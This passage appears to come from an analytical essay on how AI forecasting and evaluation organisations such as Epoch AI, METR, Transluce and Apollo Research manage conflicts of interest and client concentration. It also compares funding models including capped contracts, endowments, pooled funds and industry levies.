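The list looks fairly complete. Twelve of its 17 entries cover at least part of 2025, and Epoch counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations that year, although one entry can cover several jobs. The list shows that OpenAI hired Epoch again after the first FrontierMath contract. It also includes METR, for a software-engineering benchmark in 2025, which is useful to know before treating Epoch's and METR's findings as separate evidence.

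But Epoch's published list of engagements doesn't show how much it depends on any one client. Suppose the 17 engagements brought in $2 million. If each paid the same, OpenAI's three would account for 18% of that. If one of those three, the original FrontierMath contract, paid $1 million and the other 16 engagements paid $62,500 each, OpenAI's share would be 56%.

Epoch also doesn't say whether it adds a client's small jobs together when applying the lower threshold. If it doesn't, a fund that bought a $29,000 consultation every quarter could pay $116,000 a year without ever appearing.

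Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the percentage of its revenue that comes from employees of AI developers. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves paid nothing. The policy also commits Transluce to labelling any evaluation that a developer paid for, though it has not yet done any developer-funded evaluations.

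These figures are unflattering for a group that evaluates Anthropic's models, but they let readers judge for themselves. Epoch could likewise publish the share of its income that comes from its largest client. If an exact percentage would reveal a confidential price, a range such as 10 to 20% would be enough.

A register should also include free products. In March 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT and Codex access to MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists that access at an estimated value of $120,000. METR could make a similarly rough estimate for its free tokens.

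### What METR refuses and what its rules miss

METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but Barnes once described it as open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. On METR's 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8 million.

METR can easily afford the stricter rule now. Its *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about five times its revenue for all of 2024. Transluce, with 38% of its revenue coming from AI company employees, would have met METR's old rule but would fail the new one.

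METR's bar, as worded, covers employees but not investors or people who have just left with a large shareholding. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Transluce's percentages have a similar gap, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave.

METR's conflict policy also covers its staff. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, quotes a test from the policy. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and what the person with the conflict contributed, then ask whether publishing all of this would leave "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" with materially less trust in the assessment.

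This is a good test because it makes people imagine how their excuses would look in print. Its weakness is that METR's own staff apply it, and people with many friends at AI companies may find such friendships more normal than an outsider would.

In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are evaluating or a direct competitor, but not where they worked last year or where they have applied for a job.

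Bak-Coleman gives examples of both omissions at METR. One person who worked on an assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another had left OpenAI before working on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention this person's time there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

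The first example is less damning than it sounds, because we know about the job talks from METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers the job talks. And METR would struggle to exclude everyone who had recently worked at an AI company, since Barnes wrote that it needs people who might otherwise work at one. But *PNAS* only asks authors to declare recent interests, and METR could have done that in a sentence with no loss that I can see.

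An evaluator's ties to a competitor of the company it evaluates can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar it from the work. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations those ties affect. A forecasting group could similarly let an analyst with a job offer from Google DeepMind explain how a benchmark works, but have someone else rank the models.

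Apollo charges the companies it evaluates, so it needs different rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without the second rule, a company could pay an ordinary fee for the evaluation and later reward a favourable result with a donation. Epoch's six questions include nothing similar.

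### Caps, separate companies and outside review

Some organisations go further and change who does the paid work or how much of it they accept. In its published account of its client work, Epoch doesn't mention separate staff for clients, a cap on any one client's share, a separate company or outside review of commissioned reports. But it advertised in 2025 for a researcher to work on consultations, so it may have some division of labour.

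A group that caps the share of income it takes from any one client has to decide whether to measure that share against total income or only against fees. Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025, so a cap of 10% of total income would have let one client pay up to $1.03 million, which could have been most of Epoch's fees. A cap of 10% of fees would be much tighter, and the group would need at least ten paying clients to meet it.

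A cap on each client's share of fees can also force a group to turn away a reliable client when money is short. If a client pays $200,000 out of $1 million in fees, its share is 20%. If other clients then cancel $400,000 of work, its share rises to 33%. Six AI companies could also each stay below 10% and together provide more than half the fees. METR's old limit avoided this second problem by counting all AI company employees together.

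Putting paid work into a separate company protects the nonprofit's reputation and accounts if the company pays a fair price for what it uses. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation with outside investors. An outside firm valued the intellectual property Apollo wanted to take with it, and the new company paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo is also building a separate product arm, which will sell tools for monitoring AI agents.

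Apollo set aside one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The announcement mentions no veto, so the other two directors could presumably outvote him. Apollo will add a second mission director if the board grows to six members.

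This structure also creates a new conflict of interest, because a finding by Apollo's researchers that AI agents are hard to monitor would help to sell monitoring tools. Separate teams may reduce the temptation, but the same shareholders have a stake in both teams' results. A forecasting group would face a similar conflict over its forecasts of AI growth if it set up a company to sell data on that growth.

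Tetlock's two organisations, Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute, keep their work further apart. Neither is the other's commercial arm, so the institute loses no money if a client leaves Good Judgment. But they share a famous founder, so a scandal at one would probably hurt the other.

Outside review costs much less than setting up a new company, but its weakness is that the group picks the reviewers. A reviewer who harshly criticises a report the week before the client's deadline may not be invited again, so reviewers have some of the same reasons to be agreeable as the forecasters they are checking. The group's board could choose the reviewers instead.

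### Why a firewall is weak in a team of thirty

A firewall keeps the people who deal with paying clients from deciding the research's conclusions. A bank with hundreds of analysts can do this mostly by giving the two groups separate offices and managers. This is harder in a forecasting group of thirty, which has fewer people to divide between the two roles.

Suppose six of the thirty people handle operations and the other 24 cover six subjects, including chips, energy and benchmarks. That leaves four people per subject, and perhaps only one of the four on energy knows power grids well enough to answer Harrow Valley's questions. If she briefs the company on Tuesday and works on the public forecast on Thursday, she will still remember what its engineers told her and that they were hoping for a high number.

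Hiring a second grid expert would cost the group about $240,000 a year at Epoch's average spending per employee. Duplicating five specialists would cost $1.2 million a year, which may be as much as all of Epoch's clients pay it. The director would still read both experts' work and know which clients were about to renew.

A strict firewall would also remove much of what makes paid work useful. Epoch's fifth question is whether it can learn from the partner, and learning was its reason for working with EPRI. The public forecast will be worse if the person who hears the engineers' objections can't talk to the person writing it.

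METR has strong internal barriers to protect companies' secrets. Under the confidentiality rules METR describes, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. Staff call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR logs slips and near-misses, and new employees practise deflecting awkward questions. These measures don't separate the researchers from the company they are assessing. Those researchers know the company's secrets and are probably the ones who most need its cooperation.

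Smaller groups can get part of the benefit of a firewall. The easiest way is for the analyst to record her forecast before the first client call. If she wrote down 9 gigawatts in March and publishes 12 in September, she has to explain the change to a colleague who has had no contact with Harrow Valley. She may have excellent reasons, but the colleague can notice if her forecast seems to move in the same direction after every client conversation.

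The group can also have someone other than the analyst negotiate fees and renewals, and make sure her pay doesn't depend on them. Codenames like METR's might also let the colleague check a draft without knowing who paid for it. A codename wouldn't hide much in Harrow Valley's case, since a question about grid connections in one region more or less identifies the customer.

In its early days, Epoch tried another substitute, in which staff announced what they intended to publish and colleagues could object. In the comments on *Announcing Epoch*, a reader who worried that some research might encourage developers to build larger models asked how often colleagues had objected. The reply mentioned three in-depth conversations about particular products, none of which had substantively changed what Epoch published. Three cases are too few to judge the practice by, and they weren't about clients.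 Still, colleagues who like each other and share a budget may be less critical than outsiders would be.

### When staff leave to profit from what they learned

In April 2025 three Epoch employees, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable the full automation of the economy. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and, three months earlier, had apologised for its handling of FrontierMath. Fortune reported the backlash to the announcement (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*).

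The founders' experience at Epoch was relevant because someone who has learned to write benchmark problems is well placed to sell training tasks to AI developers. A good benchmark problem is hard and has an answer that a computer can check. Developers need tasks with the same qualities when they train a model by rewarding correct work.

Critics in the effective altruism movement complained that donors worried about AI's dangers had paid for much of Epoch's work, and now some of its best-known researchers were going to speed AI up. Some also suspected that the three had been developing the idea at Epoch, which would mean donors had in effect paid for a start-up's early research. Others feared for Epoch's reputation. According to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025), an Epoch director said sarcastically that the news was just what he had wanted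 for his birthday.

Mechanize's founders thought automation could create enormous value but that current models were too unreliable to deliver it. They have since argued that automation will come regardless of who builds it. Their defenders pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch but not Mechanize. The person who claimed that early work on Mechanize took place at Epoch was relying on a half-remembered tweet, and conceded that it would be too strong to say the three had definitely built the company there.

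Epoch says that it is neutral on whether faster AI progress is good, that its staff disagree about this, and that some of its projects may help advance AI. A donor may reasonably have hoped for something else, but it's hard to accuse Epoch of breaking a promise on this point.

The months before a forecaster leaves to start a company matter more to readers than the departure itself. Someone planning a company to automate all work benefits if investors believe such automation is possible, so readers should know about the plan if that person is also publishing forecasts about it. There is no good public evidence of when the Mechanize founders began planning their company, or that the planning affected anything they wrote at Epoch.

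People also move in the other direction. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, launched a forecasting platform at Georgetown and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. He now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman treats careers like this as a revolving door that undermines the forum's claim to independence. I think this objection is too broad, since it would also disqualify people who left a company because they disagreed with it. But readers should be able to see the career history next to the findings.

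A group can't do much to stop people from leaving. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements not to join or start a competitor. A group can require staff to report talks about other jobs and business plans early, and take them off any work those plans affect. US federal employees already have to step back from matters affecting a company while they are seeking a job there. A group's rule depends on people disclosing plans they may want to keep private, and a founder who reports only to the board can delay disclosure for a long time.

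Publishing more of the research also helps. When Epoch releases a dataset, an employee who leaves still knows how to make one but has no exclusive access to the data. Epoch doesn't publish what clients say in confidential consultations, so an analyst who heard it may leave with an advantage that outsiders can't see.

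## Whether earned revenue makes a group more independent than grants

A group's internal rules for limiting a client's influence work better when the group could survive losing that client. Earned revenue can help if the clients want different things. But at the current scale of AI forecasting groups' sales, a second large donor with a different outlook would probably make a group more independent than ten new clients would.

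### The case for earned revenue

A group with fifty customers can survive losing any one of them, unlike a group that depends on a single foundation. A foundation can close a whole programme for reasons unrelated to any group's work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes philanthropic support for organisations that assess AI as "unpredictable and insufficient".

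Foundations also tend to fund people who share their views, and a donor that can choose applicants who already believe a conclusion doesn't have to ask for it. Abramovitch blamed forecasting's continued grants on a shared culture. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, many of whose members grew with money from the effective altruism movement. The same people recur on their boards. One METR board member, for instance, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Curi reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

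An electricity company buying a forecast of power demand probably doesn't care whether the analysts worry about an AI catastrophe. A group with such clients has less need to share its donors' outlook, and can cite those clients when critics say it just speaks for its donors. A sale also shows that someone outside the donors' circle found the work worth paying for, although the corporate prediction markets showed that companies don't always find accurate forecasts worth paying for.

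Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, points out that income from a side business often comes "without strings attached", so a charity can spend it on whatever it likes. A group that sells research can spend only the profit this freely.

### The case for grants

METR's best-known work is a good example of why it calls independent funding "crucial". METR used core funding to measure how long a task AI agents could complete. It's hard to see which client would have ordered that measurement, since nobody knew beforehand how useful it would become.

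Clients may also own the work they pay for, as OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems, and they often have a financial stake in the results. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. A forecast involves much less than an audit, but a group that does both forecasting and consulting for one company would be in a similar position.

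Selling to AI companies could also prevent a group from inspecting them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with them. Epoch AI's contracts with OpenAI and Google DeepMind might disqualify it from working as an embedded evaluator at those companies, depending on what counts as significant.

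Donors can have a stake in the findings too. Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's AEF-1 standard lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Some of it came from current and former employees of those companies, though not executives. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said such people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but any who still hold shares would also lose money if an audit lowered their value.

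A group's independence depends on more than whether its money comes from grants or fees. A donor usually has no right to edit a draft or own the report, which is an advantage of grants. But a donor can decline to give again, and that may be the biggest threat to the independence of a group that relies on one foundation.

### What an unwelcome finding costs

A group can put a rough number on that threat:

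expected loss = payer's share of income × fall in its chance of renewing

Suppose a client has an 80% chance of renewing, and publishing a finding it dislikes would cut this to 30%. If the client provides 40% of the group's income, the expected loss from publishing is 20% of the group's income. If it provides 5%, the expected loss is 2.5%. For a group with Epoch's 2025 budget of about $5 million, these losses would be about $1 million and $125,000, or roughly four jobs and half a job.

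The same sum works for a foundation:

| Payer | Share of income | Fall in chance of renewal | Income at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large client | 40% | 50 points | 20% |
| Small client | 5% | 50 points | 2.5% |
| Tolerant foundation | 85% | 5 points | 4.25% |
| Less tolerant foundation | 85% | 25 points | 21.25% |

The tolerant foundation reacts a tenth as strongly as the small client, yet the group has more to lose by displeasing it. Whether clients or donors put more pressure on a group therefore depends on how they react to bad news, and nobody seems to have measured those reactions. Forecasting groups are well placed to estimate them. Before starting a project, staff could write down the chance that the client will return after each possible result, then check those guesses against whether the client does.

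The formula exaggerates the harm from losing a client, because the group no longer has to do the client's work. If a client pays $2 million a year and the group keeps a 30% margin, only $600,000 of that supports other research. Losing a $2 million core grant takes away the whole $2 million. The difference is smaller in the short run, since the group still has to pay the analysts it hired for the client until it finds them other work.

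Grants protect a group's independence better in one respect, because they commit the funder for longer. A foundation that has promised three years of support can't easily punish a finding in the first year, and by the time it decides on renewal, events may have shown that the finding was right. A client who asks a question every week can stop after any answer they dislike.

### When five payers count as one

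The concentration index measures how far a group relies on a few payers. To calculate it, square each payer's share of income and add up the results:

- One payer with 90% and another with 10%: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- Five payers with 20% each: 5 × 0.2² = 0.20

Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal payers. The five equal clients count as five, but the 90/10 split counts as only 1.2, so a small second payer hardly reduces a group's dependence on its main one.

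Almost all the donations that Epoch AI lists come from Coefficient Giving, so their index is about 0.91, equivalent to 1.1 equal payers. If ten equal clients provided 15% of Epoch's income and the donors' relative shares stayed the same, the index would fall to 0.66, or 1.5 payers. If instead a second foundation took over half of what Coefficient Giving provides, the index would fall to 0.46, or 2.2 payers.

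This assumes that the payers decide separately. A group might get 20% of its income from each of five AI companies and then forecast that AI progress is about to slow down, when all five may have told investors the opposite. If each company was certain to renew before the forecast and is only 50% likely to afterward, the group's expected loss is 5 × 20% × 0.5 = 50% of its income, the same as if one company had paid for everything. If the payers were instead an AI company, a utility, a ministry, a hedge fund and a foundation, each paying 20%, and only the AI company became less likely to renew, the expected loss would be 10%.

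AI companies don't always want the same thing. A test score that hurts OpenAI may help Google DeepMind, so a group that ranks models can treat the five companies as roughly five separate payers. A group that forecasts the growth of the whole industry can't, because all five probably have similar interests in that forecast.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. For equal payers, the index can allow for shared interests with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if payers decide to leave independently and 1 if they always leave together:

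equivalent number of payers = 1 ÷ (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

Here n is the actual number of payers. With five companies, the results are:

| Correlation between payers | Five companies count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 |

Signing up more AI companies soon stops making a group more independent. At a correlation of 0.5 between them, even a hundred would count as fewer than two independent clients. Nobody knows the true correlation, so when a group reports its index, it is safest to add all the AI companies' shares together before squaring them. It should do the same for foundations that draw on the same advisers or the same movement. Some donor lists that appear diverse would then look much shorter.

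### What happened to charities that sold more

Earned revenue would add less to a group's independence if it drove donors away. Hung combined 298 estimates from 25 studies of charities' commercial income and donations. The average correlation was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.063 to −0.006), which is a very weak negative link. Hung concludes that each extra dollar of commercial income costs a charity three cents in donations, but a correlation doesn't measure amounts of money. Studies of American charities, which supplied 253 of the estimates, found a more negative link than studies elsewhere.

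An older American study, reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2004), found a much larger effect. It covered nonprofits that reported taxable business income in 1995. Each dollar of such sales displaced 59 cents of later donations to arts and cultural organisations, and 55 cents to human-service and public-benefit groups. In Hung's comparison, however, studies of unrelated business income tended to find a slightly more positive link with donations than studies of all commercial income did.

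When a group's margins are thin, the size of the drop in donations can determine whether selling research leaves it with more money or less. If a forecasting group keeps 30 cents of every dollar it earns and loses three cents in donations, it has 27 cents more for public research than if it had sold nothing. If it loses 59 cents in donations, it has 29 cents less.

The amount a charity sells may also affect its donations. Lee, Lu and Shon (2021) followed American arts and cultural nonprofits from 2008 to 2016 and found that donations rose with commercial revenue up to a point, then fell. Herzer and Nunnenkamp found that among American charities working in international development, commercial revenue displaced private donations in the long run, while government grants attracted more of them.

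Most charities in such studies have many donors, who may know little about the charity's finances. A forecasting group often relies on one or two foundations, which can ask to see every contract. Client work evidently didn't deter Coefficient Giving, which made its largest grant to Epoch in October 2026, after Epoch had worked for more than a dozen clients. Another foundation might conclude from the same client list that Epoch needed less help.

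There is also evidence on whether sales change what charities do. In *More Easy to Serve Inc*, Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues (2025) surveyed nonprofit leaders in Belgium, Sweden and the United States. When asked whether their organisation sometimes put people who were easy to reach ahead of people with more complex needs, about 20% of the 751 who answered agreed to some degree. A forecasting group could make the same mistake by choosing questions that are easy to sell over questions that are hard to answer.

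On the survey's nine-point scale, each extra percentage point of income from commercial sources was associated with a rise of 0.01 points. Suykens and colleagues call this minor, but it implies a difference of about one point between a charity with no commercial income and one with only commercial income. The difference between charities facing the least and the most competition for money was about 1.2 points. Groups that depend on grants also compete for money, so giving up clients wouldn't remove the temptation.

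The survey can't show cause and effect, since charities that already preferred easy cases may have found it easier to sell their services. Fewer than one in five of the organisations contacted completed the survey, and leaders may be reluctant to admit neglecting difficult people.

*Advocating with a commercial mindset*, which used a survey of 336 service charities in China, is the closest study to the problem of unwelcome findings. It compared the charities' efforts to influence policy with the share of their income that was commercial. Advocacy rose with that share up to a point, then declined. This may be because some earned income gives a charity the confidence to speak up, but a charity that earns a lot has to worry about losing customers. The same explanation could plausibly apply to forecasting groups, but the turning point for Chinese service charities is weak evidence of where theirs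 would be.

A side business can also distract a charity from its work. Rebecca Tekula studied tax forms from 700 social-service organisations in Manhattan between 2000 and 2005 and found that those with unrelated businesses were often less efficient than their peers, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2010). The Conversation's *How nonprofits can use business as a force for good* is more optimistic. It draws on 14 years of applications to a Canadian funder and reports that charities learned to tie their commercial work more closely to their social goals. The applicants were asking for money, though, so they had a reason to describe their plans that way. Forecasting groups mostly sell work close to their purpose, so the Canadian charities may be the better comparison.

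### Capped contracts, endowments, pooled funds and levies

Several arrangements try to combine money from interested parties with freedom from them:

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the money continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Core grants with capped contracts | Each donor and client | One donor may still dominate |
| Endowment | The group, within the terms of the gift | Very expensive |
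| Pooled fund | The fund's manager | Many donors become one payer |
| Voluntary levy | The fund, while companies keep contributing | Companies can stop paying |
| Compulsory levy | An administrator set up by law | Needs legislation, and the administrator could be biased |

Combining core grants with capped contracts needs the least change. Forecasting groups could borrow details from the 10% limit for US credit rating agencies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an agency counts everything a client pays for any service, after rebates. It also gives the SEC a yearly list of its 20 largest customers and what each paid, and can ask for the list to be kept confidential. A forecasting group could give a similar list to its board or an outside reviewer without publishing its prices.

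The American cap applies only to income from the previous year, so a new client could provide half of this year's income without breaking it. A forecasting group should also apply its cap to contracts it is about to sign.

An endowment offers more freedom but requires a lot of money. A group that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need $125 million to cover Epoch's 2025 budget. Investing all of Epoch's $22.7 million grant would provide about $900,000 a year, enough for fewer than four people. A fund spent over a fixed period needs much less money. Spending $5 million a year for six years would take $30 million before any investment returns. Donors who expect the next few years to matter most for AI also have little reason to fund research decades from now.

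Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has some protection from pressure by Meta, its funder. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Meta put an initial $130 million, intended to last six years, into a trust that it can't revoke. Nobody can end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so this protection weakens as the money runs down.

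Pooled funds collect money from many donors and let a manager distribute it. METR receives some of its income from pools run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. This gives METR some protection, because an unhappy donor can't single it out for cuts without persuading the manager. But if the manager decides to stop funding METR, it loses all its income from that pool at once, so the concentration index should count a pool of a hundred donors as one payer.

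Pooled funding is safer if its contributors want different things. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other. A similar institute might work well for forecasting AI's electricity use, funded by utilities, AI companies and consumer groups.

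Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay a levy of perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate the levy at $10 million to $50 million per company, so one company's contribution would be two to ten times what Epoch spent in 2025. They suggest starting through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. That would be quick, but a company that disliked the results could leave.

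Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, as US law does for the fees that support the body overseeing company auditors. Neither AI companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund's administrator. Evaluators would bid by submitting plans, and a committee would choose among them. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block a repeat. Kalkar and her colleagues work in AI evaluation and might benefit from such a fund, though the safeguards would apply to them too.

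*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests insurers as another possible payer, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. This could work well for common failures that lead to claims within a few years. It is less promising for rare disasters, which could bankrupt an insurer no matter how much it had paid for the forecast.

These levies are designed to pay for testing a particular company's AI, and it isn't obvious which company to bill for a forecast of the whole industry's growth. Kalkar and colleagues set aside money for shared methods that everyone could use, and an administrator might stretch this to include public data on AI trends. Such a levy is still only a proposal. California passed a law in September 2026 to approve independent evaluators, but it doesn't require AI companies to hire one.

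A compulsory levy would protect a group from the companies but leave it dependent on the administrator. A forecaster predicting a slump might be no safer than before if a government that had promised an AI boom appointed that administrator. Koivula and Tlaie's formula also ties the fund's income to AI investment, so everyone it paid would benefit slightly if the boom continued.
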